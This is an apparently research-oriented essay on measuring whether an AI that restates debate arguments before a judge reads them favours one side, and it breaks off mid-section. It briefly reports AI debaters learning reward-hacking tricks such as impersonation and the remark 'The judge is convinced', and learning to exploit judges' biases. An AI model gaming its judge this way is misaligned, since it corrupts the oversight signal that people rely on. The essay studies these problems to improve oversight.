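# Testing whether an AI that rewrites arguments favours one side

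## The rewriting step and what counts as bias in it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks the winner. In some proposals, another AI system, the rewriter, restates both sides' arguments in one standard form before the judge reads them, so that the judge compares two texts of similar length, tone and layout.

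The rewriter should be neutral but may not be. If it weakens one side's case more than the other's, that side loses debates it would have won in its own words. A judge who sees only the rewritten text cannot detect this. Researchers can test for bias by comparing arguments before and after rewriting, swapping the names and order of the sides, crediting the same argument to different authors, or giving raw debates to some judges and rewritten ones to others. No published study appears to have run all of these tests on a rewriting step in AI debate. Most of the evidence comes from studies of AI systems that edit, summarise or judge text, so it applies only to the extent that a rewriter behaves like those systems.

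### Debate and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In training, an agent earns a reward only if the judge picks it, so each has an incentive to find flaws in what the other said.

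In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until the Alaska agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once an agent raises it. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment.

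In the original version of debate, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other, which lets them score the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used this setup with ten scientific and technological topics, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a substantial gain, though they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

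The results of debate depend heavily on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that removes biases and extends the judge's reasoning when the judge is strong. If the judge is weak, the debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases, and the verdicts get worse.

### Why standardise the arguments

Two arguments of equal merit can differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and one of them has to come first. Judges respond to such differences. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had already raised the question of whether some styles of debate are easier to judge, in which case developers could restrict debaters to those styles.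 Calm, factual statements are the obvious candidate, though the paper also raised the possibility that people judge emotional debates better.

The simplest way to restrict style is to instruct the debaters. Carro and colleagues told theirs to stay within 100 words a turn. But an instruction is weak when training rewards what it forbids. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge's verdicts served as the training reward. When one model argued without an opponent, it learned tricks including impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A rewriter could remove those remarks even if the debater had learned to make them.

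The drawback of rewriting is that the debaters lose control of their wording. A debater has good reason to protect the detail its case depends on, but the rewriter has no stake in the outcome. Suppose the rewriter turns "expedited service takes two weeks" into "expedited service can shorten the wait". The new sentence is fluent, true and about as long as the old one. But it no longer answers the objection, because the judge can't tell whether the passport will arrive in time, so the debater arguing for Bali loses. When language models edit text, they sometimes change its meaning in this way.

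A standard form may also suit one kind of argument better than another. A template of numbered claims, each with its evidence, suits a chain of deductions better than a case built on many weak signs, which persuade only in combination and look feeble when listed separately. Irving and colleagues had a related worry about probabilistic arguments and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. If a rewriter drops those statements, an opponent could attack every weak point as an overclaim.

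*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that scalable oversight protocols (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the input should not produce drastically different outputs. The agenda calls for experiments with human subjects to see what small changes do in practice, and lists this among the questions on which the institute knew of no prior work. Standardising an argument is meant to be a small change, so testing a rewriter is one way to study this question. The agenda also suggests using paraphrasers to let human auditors review AI actions that involve confidential material.

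Stability and neutrality are separate properties, however. A rewriter could flip many verdicts equally in both directions, making the protocol unstable without favouring either side. It could also change very few verdicts but still give one side three extra wins in a hundred.

### Why a small systematic error matters in training

Three wins in a hundred sounds tolerable. It is much less so when the verdicts train the debaters.

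In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make an AI system honest. The judge, either a human or a model that simulates human judgement, supplies the reward. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

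Suppose an honest way of arguing wins 51% of debates against some opponent and a slightly misleading way wins 49%. If the judge randomly reverses 10% of verdicts regardless of side, a win rate of *p* becomes 0.8*p* + 0.1, so the two rates become 50.8% and 49.2%. The smaller gap slows training, but the honest strategy still wins more often. Now suppose instead that the judge makes no random errors, but the rewriter adds three percentage points to the misleading strategy's win rate, perhaps because vague claims lose less than exact ones when restated. The misleading strategy then wins 52% of debates and the honest one 51%, so training moves towards the misleading one.

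More data doesn't remove the three-point bias. Over 10,000 independent debates between equal sides, chance moves the overall win rate by about half a point either way. The bias stays at three points, and a model trained for longer only learns it more reliably.

Debaters may also make the error larger by seeking it out. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems that learn to exploit their judges' biases. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but pooling votes can amplify a bias that jurors share. Adding jurors cannot average out the effect of a rewriter's changes, because every juror reads the same altered text.

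### The pipeline and the definition of tilt

Call the two sides A and B, where a side is the answer that a debater defends. Let *a* and *b* be their raw arguments, as the debaters wrote them. The rewriter *R* turns these into *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*). The judge reads a pair of texts and returns a verdict *V*, which is either A or B. The tilt towards A is the change in A's chance of winning that the rewriting step causes:

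$$\text{tilt}_A = P(V = A \mid R(a), R(b)) - P(V = A \mid a, b)$$

The tilt towards A is in percentage points. If the judge must choose a winner, the tilt towards B is the same number with the opposite sign.

Because tilt is a difference, it excludes any advantage already present in the raw debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that when debaters speak in sequence, the second one has an advantage. That may be a flaw in the debate, but it isn't tilt unless rewriting changes its size. The same goes for a judge's preference for whichever side comes first, provided that judges see the sides in the same order in the raw and rewritten debates. But if standardising makes two arguments look alike, a judge may rely more on their order, and rewriting would then cause a tilt even if it treated both texts fairly.

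Here *a* and *b* stand for everything each side said, and the rewriter starts only when the debate is over. If the debaters instead replied to each other's rewritten turns, their later arguments would change too, and the test would no longer compare two versions of the same debate. Whoever runs the test also needs to decide, before measuring anything, whether the rewriter handles each argument in a separate run or reads both together. If it handles them separately and has no information about which side spoke first, the order of the sides cannot influence the restatement.

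An invented example shows how the definition works and how it can mislead. In four debates about city policy, side A always argues for a change and side B against it. Large groups of judges read each debate, some in the raw version and others in the rewritten one.

| Debate | A's wins, raw | A's wins, rewritten | Change for A (points) | Worse-written side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | +8 | A |
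| 2 | 62% | 56% | −6 | B |
| 3 | 45% | 55% | +10 | A |
| 4 | 57% | 53% | −4 | B |
| Average | 51% | 53% | +2 | |

The average tilt is two points towards A, the side in favour of change. The last column shows a much stronger pattern. In every debate, the side whose raw argument was worse written gained, by an average of seven points. The rewriter helped that side by narrowing the difference in writing quality, an effect called equalisation. Each side was the worse writer twice, so equalisation cancels out of A's average and leaves the two points.

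If A had been the worse writer in all four debates and the rewriter had behaved the same way, the average would have been nine points. A researcher could easily have reported that the rewriter favours change, even though seven of those nine points had nothing to do with change.

Researchers have to define "side A" by a property they care about, such as speaking first, arguing for the motion or defending the true answer. If a coin toss decides which side is called A in each debate, any tilt towards A will average out to about zero, however biased the rewriter is. If the property is being the worse-written side, independent readers should rate the writing beforehand. Researchers shouldn't use the result of the raw debate to identify that side, because some sides lose a first vote by chance and would do better in a second vote even without rewriting.

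### Random variation in the rewriting

A language model usually produces a different text each time it runs. In one run the rewriter may drop A's best statistic, and in the next it may keep the statistic and blur B's main objection. A single rewritten debate can therefore be unfair to one side even if the rewriter favours neither on average. Tilt is the unfairness that remains after averaging over many runs and many debates.

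To distinguish inconsistency from bias, researchers can rewrite the same debate several times and give each version to different judges. If side A's share of the verdicts varies around the share it gets when judges read the original debate, the rewriter is inconsistent. If it varies around a level five points higher, the rewriter also favours side A in that debate. Setting the software to always return the same text would hide the inconsistency without removing it, because each debate would still be judged on one arbitrary rewrite.

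Scatter mainly makes training less efficient, for the reasons Buhl and colleagues give. It is more serious when a single debate settles a decision, because the losing side has no later runs in which to recover.

### Possible causes and the tests that isolate them

A measured tilt could come from at least five sources. The rewriter may respond to the side label, such as A, B, Pro or Con. It may respond to order, for instance by restating the first argument in full and compressing the next. It may respond to the stated author, treating a claim more cautiously when the prompt credits it to a company rather than a university. It may respond to the conclusion, restating a position more forcefully when its training data supports that position than when the data opposes it. And it may respond to the quality of the raw writing, which produces equalisation.

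Research on AI evaluators gives some reason to expect the effects of order and authorship. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues twelve biases in language models that judge answers, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers, answers the model wrote itself and answers that cite an authority, even a made-up one. A rewriter is often the same kind of model, so it might have similar biases. If a debater and the rewriter are copies of one model, the rewriter may leave that debater's familiar prose almost untouched and paraphrase the opponent's heavily, with more risk of losing part of the opponent's argument. This is a guess, because a model that prefers its own style when it picks a winner may still restate other styles accurately.

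*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* found that models persuade better when they defend positions they already hold. In pairwise comparisons, though, arguments against the models' beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings. So even someone who knew which conclusion a rewriter favoured could not safely predict which side its restatements would help.

Ye and colleagues tested for bias by changing only one feature of the material and checking whether the verdict changed. This method, called a counterfactual test, also works for a rewriter. The table below pairs each cause with the test that isolates it.

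| Possible cause | Counterfactual test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Side label | Rewrite the same two arguments again with the labels exchanged and the order fixed | The advantage moves with the label |
| Order | Rewrite them again in the opposite order with the labels fixed | The advantage moves with the place in the order |
| Stated author | Keep the text and change only the attribution, the statement of who made the argument | The advantage moves with the name |
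| Conclusion argued for | Write mirrored arguments for opposite conclusions, matched in reasoning, evidence and prose, and balance label, order and author | The advantage stays with one position through every swap |
| Quality of the raw writing | Write one argument in a clear and a clumsy version with the same content, and rewrite each against the same opponent | The clumsy version gains more from rewriting than the clear one |

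Labels, order and names are easy to change without changing the argument, but reversing the conclusion makes it a different argument. Even when two opposing arguments are closely matched, a sceptic can always point to some remaining difference in the evidence, so a finding that the rewriter favours certain conclusions will usually be the most open to dispute.

Causes can also interact. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes when another factor changes. For example, the label "Con" might have no effect on the score in a debate about arithmetic but lower it by three points in a debate about immigration. An experiment that swapped labels only in arithmetic debates would correctly show no effect there, but it would miss the effect in immigration debates.

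### Whether equalisation is a fault

Equalisation is the one effect that a rewriter's designers may want. If a correct answer keeps losing because its debater writes badly, improving that debater's writing is the purpose of the step. But if clear writing is a sign of a better case, the same improvement removes information the judge could have used.

The effect on accuracy is easy to write down in a simple case. Suppose rewriting moves *e* points towards the worse-written side in every debate, and that side is right in a fraction *w* of them. The judge's accuracy rises by *e* whenever the worse-written side is right and falls by *e* whenever it is wrong, so the average change is

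$$e\,w - e\,(1 - w) = e\,(2w - 1)$$

With the example's seven points, accuracy rises by 1.4 points if the worse writer is right 60% of the time, falls by 1.4 points if the worse writer is right 40% of the time, and does not change at 50%. Even strong equalisation has little effect on accuracy unless writing quality predicts well, in either direction, who is right.

UK AISI notes that non-experts can judge whether an expert is trustworthy from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, which counts against removing these features in the rewrite. But the observation concerns human experts, and training that rewards winning encourages an AI debater to sound crisp and confident whether it is right or wrong.

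Whether to equalise the clarity of the two sides probably depends on who is debating. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, so neither side had the more skilful writer. With equal writers, a difference in clarity may well come from the case itself, since a debater with a false answer has to work around awkward evidence, and equalising clarity would hide that weakness. When a strong model faces a weaker one, clarity mostly reflects which side had the better writer, so there is a good argument for equalising it. Researchers can estimate *w* on questions with known answers, but it could be different on the questions debate is meant for, where nobody has the answer to check against.

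## Comparing arguments before and after rewriting

The cheapest way to test a rewriter is to score each argument before and after rewriting and check whether one side's scores changed more than the other's. The score can measure anything a judge might respond to, such as how strongly the text supports its side, how certain it sounds or how many of the debater's points it includes. Software can do the scoring without judges, so a team can test thousands of arguments before recruiting any.

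Let *s*(*x*) be the score of a text *x*, where a higher score is better for the side making the argument. The quantity to estimate is the average change for side A minus the average change for side B:

$$D = \overline{s(R(a)) - s(a)} \;-\; \overline{s(R(b)) - s(b)}$$

The bars stand for averages over many debates. If the rewriter makes every argument sound more confident by the same amount, both averages rise and *D* stays at zero. *D* differs from tilt because it is in units of the score, while tilt is in percentage points of wins.

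### Shifts in stance

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and atheism. They asked the models to turn single-sentence arguments into social media posts and to improve existing Twitter posts, keeping the user's voice and meaning in both cases. They made each request in three different wordings and ran each wording five times, which gave 15 rewrites per text.

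Five classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures whether it is closer to the average embedding of human texts labelled "in favour" or of those labelled "against". The final score is an average of the five results, with more weight given to the more accurate classifiers. On texts with known labels, the final score matched the labelled side 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the topic.

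The shift β is the score of the rewrite minus the score of the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted a model of this form to the shifts for each topic and each language model:

$$\beta_{ijk} = \mu + \gamma z_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

*z* indicates whether original text *i* was for or against, *u* is an effect specific to that text, *v* is an effect specific to request wording *j*, and ε is the remaining variation for rewrite *k*. The text effect matters because 15 rewrites of one post are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. The 400 posts on feminism give up to 6,000 rewrites, but a few odd posts could still distort the result if the analysis treated every rewrite as independent.

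If *z* takes symmetric values such as −½ and +½, the intercept μ is the average shift with texts for and against weighted equally. With the common coding of 0 and 1, it is the average shift for one stance only. Suppose symmetric coding is used, and posts in favour move from 0.80 to 0.88 while posts against move from 0.20 to 0.22. The intercept is the average of 0.08 and 0.02, or 0.05. The posts in favour became stronger by 0.08, and the posts against became weaker by 0.02, because a higher score means a weaker argument against. So *D* is 0.10, twice the intercept. If the posts against had moved from 0.20 to 0.12 instead, both sides would have become more extreme by the same amount, and the intercept and *D* would both be zero.

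For gemma-3-12b-it, an open model from Google, the intercept differed from zero on all six Twitter topics. The shift was towards "in favour" on five topics and towards "against" on atheism. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift. To check the scoring, Tsirtsis and colleagues added political viewpoints to the instructions, and the shifts changed in the expected directions.

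They also asked the models to write their own statement on each topic and scored it the same way. The models' stated opinions correlated with their shifts at 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote favourably about it in their own statements but moved people's posts against it.

The example posts suggest a possible reason. Some of the posts against atheism are Bible verses or devotional remarks, which a model can easily polish and make warmer. Some of the posts in favour of atheism mock religious claims, and toning down the mockery removes most of the argument. If this guess is right, the models were responding to tone rather than to atheism. Either way, a team can't show that a rewriter is even-handed by asking for its opinions and finding them balanced.

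This evidence is about editing, not debate. The texts were a few sentences long, and one of the three requests asked for a "more engaging" post, which nobody would ask of a neutral rewriter. The evidence is still relevant because the models had explicit instructions to preserve meaning, and a rewriter would get similar ones.

### Rewrites that change sides

In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out every rewrite that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original. They reasoned that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their own view. In a debate where the rewritten text goes straight to the judge, nobody approves the rewrite first, so a reversed argument would count.

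One example is a sarcastic post about ice cracking in summer that ends with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model rewrote it as a sincere warning with a hashtag calling for climate action, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.97. Reversing a post's position is the largest kind of error a rewriter can make, and the main analysis excluded it.

The exclusion matters because most of these reversals are in the same direction. The table shows how often they occurred for gemma-3-12b-it and gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment.

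| Topic | gemma: against → in favour | gemma: in favour → against | gpt: against → in favour | gpt: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

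Suppose that 60 of 100 posts against feminism change sides, with an average shift of 0.6, and the other 40 shift by an average of 0.1. The average shift across all 100 posts is 0.4, but it falls to 0.1 if the posts that changed sides are excluded. Worse, a rewriter could reverse a tenth of one side's arguments and leave everything else untouched, and an analysis that excluded the reversed arguments would show no bias.

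Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated their analysis with the reversed posts included, and their conclusions stayed qualitatively the same because the reversals mostly went in the same direction as the smaller shifts. This was true of the models they studied, but anyone testing a new rewriter shouldn't assume it.

Refusals also need care, because if a rewriter refuses one side's arguments more often, dropping the refusals from the data hides the most unequal treatment. The researchers removed cases in which a model declined to edit a text, often because the text was offensive. Most models refused less than 2% of the Twitter posts, but gpt-oss-20b refused almost 9%.

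Rewriting can strengthen or weaken a stance as well as reverse it. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested AI-mediated messages on 112 propositions, each from five starting stances, and separated changes that strengthened a stance from changes that weakened or reversed it. All nine models in its main comparison strengthened stances more often than they weakened them, though for two of them reversal was the most common change. The paper also tried to reduce these changes by adding two reflection steps. For messages that began at "Agree", this replaced some of the strengthening with reversals, which rose from 7.6% to 25.2%. Measuring only strengthening would have made this look like an improvement.

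Strengthening every stance does not by itself favour a side, but it can if one side's arguments start out milder than the other's, since a mild argument has more room to become stronger than one already at the end of the scale.

### Changes in certainty

A rewrite can change how sure an argument sounds without changing which side it supports. Belem, Wu and colleagues measured this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), using 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones as news, and simplified the medical ones for patients.

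Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, then compared each original with its rewrite. The researchers labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original, and the model rated which was more certain on a five-point scale. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the texts swapped. If the two answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted a tie. They used comparisons because older classifiers, which score one text at a time, gave nearly every text a high score and missed the differences.

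To validate the measure, Belem and colleagues had 138 people judge 240 pairs of texts in the same way, and kept the answers of the 129 who passed their quality checks. These people agreed with one another only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's answers correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model therefore represents the group better than one person would, though that is a low standard. The measure is good enough for averages over hundreds of arguments but too noisy to determine whether a particular debater's argument came out too confident.

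Averaged over the tasks, the models changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of sentences. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it, but gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the medical ones. Larger models did not reliably do better. The share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 75% for the smallest Claude model to 56% for the largest, but it did not fall with size in the GPT family.

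Belem and colleagues also tested 500 academic abstracts, where the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Of the texts tested, the abstracts are the closest in length to a debater's argument, but the researchers had not validated the scoring of whole documents against human judgements.

In another test, the models always chose the most probable next word, which removes most of the random variation between runs. Certainty changed more often, and most of the extra changes were increases. A team that uses this setting to make its rewriter consistent may therefore make it more biased.

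### How removing hedges can favour one side

A rewriter that tends to remove hedges can favour one side even if it treats both sides the same way. Suppose two debaters, A and B, each make ten claims about a drug. A hedges six of them, writing that the drug "may" shorten the illness and "probably" lowers costs, while B hedges two. If the rewriter removes half of each debater's hedges, three of A's claims will sound firmer than A intended, compared with one of B's.

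If the rewriter removes each hedge with probability *q*, and the sides have *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> hedged claims, the expected difference is

$$q\,(h_A - h_B)$$

which is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2 claims in A's favour. The difference disappears only if the rewriter keeps every hedge or both sides hedged equally.

The count may underestimate the harm to B. B might have replied that A claims only that the drug "may" work. After the rewriting, that reply appears next to a text in which A flatly asserts that the drug works, so B seems to have misread A. B can't explain, because the rewriting happens after the debate.

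Researchers should therefore report two numbers for each side: the total change in certainty and the share of hedges removed. In the example, the totals differ but the shares are equal, so the cause is a general tendency to remove hedges, which happened to help A more. If the rewriter had removed 70% of A's hedges and 30% of B's, the researchers would have to look for a difference between the sides, such as their labels, order or conclusions.

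Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. These instructions reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. Even equal numbers of increases and decreases could still favour one side in a debate. Without the extra instructions, most models raised the certainty of more than half of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered that of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. If this pattern persists with the instructions, rewriting would still help the side that hedged more and hurt the side that wrote confidently.

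Unlike the shifts in stance, the changes in certainty were not meaningfully related to the models' support for the claims. Belem and colleagues measured whether each model supported the scientific claims it was rewriting, and found a correlation of about −0.1 between that support and the change in certainty. So a rewriter might favour some conclusions by shifting stance and also favour cautious writers by changing certainty, and a single score would not reveal both.

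Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five, with each pass starting from the previous output. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first pass. If a system rewrites the whole transcript again after every turn, opening arguments go through more passes than closing ones. Rewriting each argument once, from the raw text, avoids this difference.

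### Comparing the rewriter with the author

Putting an argument into any standard form requires some changes, so a researcher needs to know roughly how much change is normal. One benchmark is how much authors change their own work when they revise it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, so they could compare each student's revision with the models' revisions of the same draft.

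In an embedding of the essays, the students' revisions moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies and 1 means no words in common, the students' revisions were typically 0.2 to 0.3 from their drafts. General revisions by claude-haiku averaged 0.48, and many of gpt-5-mini's were above 0.7.

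Even a grammar edit can damage an argument. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked only to fix the grammar, claude-haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and therefore America is not ready. The edit removed the "perhaps" and reversed the premise so that it contradicts the conclusion, an error a judge would blame on the debater.

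Abdulhai and colleagues interpret their examples as a drift towards support for self-driving cars. The examples are suggestive but few, and the common direction in the embedding could reflect formal prose as easily as opinion. Since the students argued for or against the cars, the same data could be used to test this directly by comparing the shift in the two groups. The direction of such effects also seems to depend on the task. In another part of the study, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a model were more likely to stay neutral, the opposite of the strengthening in *Stance Drift*.

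Some style changes could affect one side more than the other. The models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. A debater who argues from personal testimony needs "I" and "we" more than one who argues from statistics.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about some of the same essays. They asked models to improve arguments from several collections, then compared the originals with the rewrites on 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and persuasiveness. They concluded that the models made arguments more focused and left the meaning unchanged. Two reviewers who did not know which text was which usually preferred the rewrite.

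The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. To assess meaning, Huber and Niklaus relied mainly on tone, rhetorical structure and an automatic score for properties such as grammar and coherence, plus their own reading of ten texts from each collection. None of the automatic measures would detect that "cons outweigh perks" had been reversed. The embeddings that Abdulhai and colleagues used can show a large change when only the style has changed. For a debate, stance and certainty are safer measures than embeddings or the automatic measures Huber and Niklaus used.

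Huber and Niklaus's structural findings still help predict which debaters a rewriter might hurt. The models shortened the longer texts, by 5% to 37% on average, and lengthened the very short ones by about 40%. Evening out length in this way favours whichever side would otherwise lose by being too brief or too long. The models mostly shortened texts by merging sentences. When Llama 3.1, the strongest model tested, rewrote first drafts of the student essays, the number of sentences that counted as premises (reasons given for a claim) fell by about five, while the number of claims barely changed. Part of that loss comes from the counting, because two premises merged into one sentence count as one. But a side with one well-supported claim has more to lose from such merging than a side with many bare assertions.

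Llama also copied peculiarities of style. When an author cited references, the model sometimes invented more. In a debate, invented references would make the side that cites sources look better supported, or get it accused of fabrication if the judge looks them up.

### Points that disappear

A rewriter can also leave out a point. The best evidence on unequal omission comes from *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), in which five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups.

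Ordinary measures of summary quality are poor at detecting this problem. In a made-up debate about office spending, a common similarity score gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' positions and 0.62 to a correct paraphrase. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored the summary one speaker at a time. A separate model extracted everything the summary attributed to a speaker, and the software compared this with the original speech. With this method, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. The method also separates omissions, which are parts of the speech with no match in the summary, from inventions, which are statements the summary attributes to the speaker that have no match in the speech.

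Three experts checked the extraction step on 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96% of the time. A researcher could apply the same method to a rewriter by extracting each debater's points from the rewritten text and counting how many of the points from the original text remain.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The two Claude models represented early speakers better, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers and ignored many in the middle. GPT-5 showed little effect of order. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect, but summarising each speech separately before combining them reduced it. This is a good reason to have a rewriter process each argument in a separate run. Middle turns could also be neglected in a two-sided debate that runs for several turns.

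The summaries were also less faithful to speakers whose languages have less online text. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so the models may not be the only cause. The researchers compared every summary with the speech in its original language, and both the translations and the multilingual scoring software could have introduced errors.

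Most of the models covered speeches by left-of-centre groups more completely. The difference came mainly from what the summaries left out. With Phi-4, it became visible only after the researchers reduced the effect of speaking order, because the original summaries omitted so many speakers that they hid any difference between parties. A test of a rewriter with a strong position effect may miss political bias for the same reason.

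The party result does not establish that the models favour the left. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for when each person spoke but not for what they said, which differs between parties. Left-of-centre speakers may have made more concrete proposals, and the models may have kept proposals and dropped general remarks, whoever made them. Or their speeches may have been shorter and easier to cover in full. Either would produce the same statistical result as a preference for the left.

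Researchers could control for length or the number of proposals, but not for differences they haven't measured. No set of observed debates contains the same speech given by members of two parties. Researchers therefore have to keep the text the same and change its attribution to separate the effect of party from that of content.

Summaries are also more likely than rewrites to omit points, because a summary has to drop most of the material. The European Parliament results are therefore better evidence about whose points get left out than about how much a rewriter would leave out.

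### Errors in the scoring

All these tests depend on software that makes mistakes. As with a judge's mistakes, the random ones average out, but those that affect one side more than the other have the same effect on the results as bias in the rewriter. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such errors can distort a result even when accuracy is high.

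Suppose a classifier labels 90% of rewritten texts correctly overall, but mislabels 15% of those against a motion and only 5% of those in favour. If researchers start with raw texts that it classified correctly, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, a rewriter that changed no meaning would still appear to reverse 15% of the arguments against the motion and 5% of those in favour. This error could explain some of the smaller gaps in the table of reversals, but it could hardly explain the gap between 61% and 0.4%.

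Scores for rewritten text may be unreliable because classifiers such as those in Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiment were trained on text written by people, while the rewrites are in the smoother prose of a language model. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that edits that preserve meaning can change a language model's judgement of political stance. Part of a measured shift could therefore come from the effect of new wording on the scorer. Researchers can check for this by scoring paraphrases that human readers have confirmed to be faithful, since any shift in those scores is the scorer's error.

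Researchers can also correct the estimate with a sample of human ratings. Suppose the software finds *D* = 0.06 over 5,000 pairs of arguments. People then rate a random 300 of the pairs, for which the software gives 0.05 and the people give 0.01. The software is too high by 0.04 on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 0.02. The general form is

$$\hat{D} = D_{\text{software, all}} + \left(D_{\text{human, sample}} - D_{\text{software, sample}}\right)$$

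*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes more refined versions of this idea. One gives valid results however biased the software is, provided that every text had a known, nonzero chance of going to a human rater. Using only the 300 human ratings would also be unbiased, but much noisier. Replacing the software's scores with the human ones for those 300 pairs would leave the error in the other 4,700. The correction is only as good as the human ratings, so where people agree as weakly as they did about certainty, each text needs several raters.

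### From changed text to changed verdicts

We could measure every change to the text perfectly and still not know how much the rewriter helps one side win. A rewriter could replace half of a debater's vocabulary without changing any verdicts. None of these studies recorded debate verdicts, so nobody knows how much a stance shift of 0.05 or the loss of three hedges changes a side's win rate.

Missing a change that matters is the more dangerous error. In the holiday debate, the Bali debater lost because the rewriter dropped the detail that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The scores described here could easily miss that omission, because the rewritten sentence still supports Bali, sounds about as confident and has the same number of premises. Even a check for omissions might well count the point as present. Each argument is scored on its own, but the importance of a detail often depends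 on what the opponent said.

A team can check whether its text scores matter to judges by collecting both scores and verdicts on a few hundred debates. If verdicts change most in the debates where the scores changed most, the team can use the scores in place of judges when it compares many versions of a rewriter. If not, the scores probably measure something that judges ignore, and a *D* of zero doesn't show that the rewriter is neutral.

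## Swapping side labels and speaking order

A before-and-after comparison can show that a rewriter kept more of one side's case, but not why. The rewriter may have favoured that side because of its argument, or only because the argument came first or was labelled A. Researchers can test this by giving it the same two arguments again with the labels or the order swapped.

### The four runs

In the original run, the rewriter reads argument X first, labelled A, and then argument Y, labelled B. The researchers then repeat the run three times, swapping only the labels, then only the order, then both. Each run needs a fresh session, because a model that can still see its earlier rewrite may copy from it.

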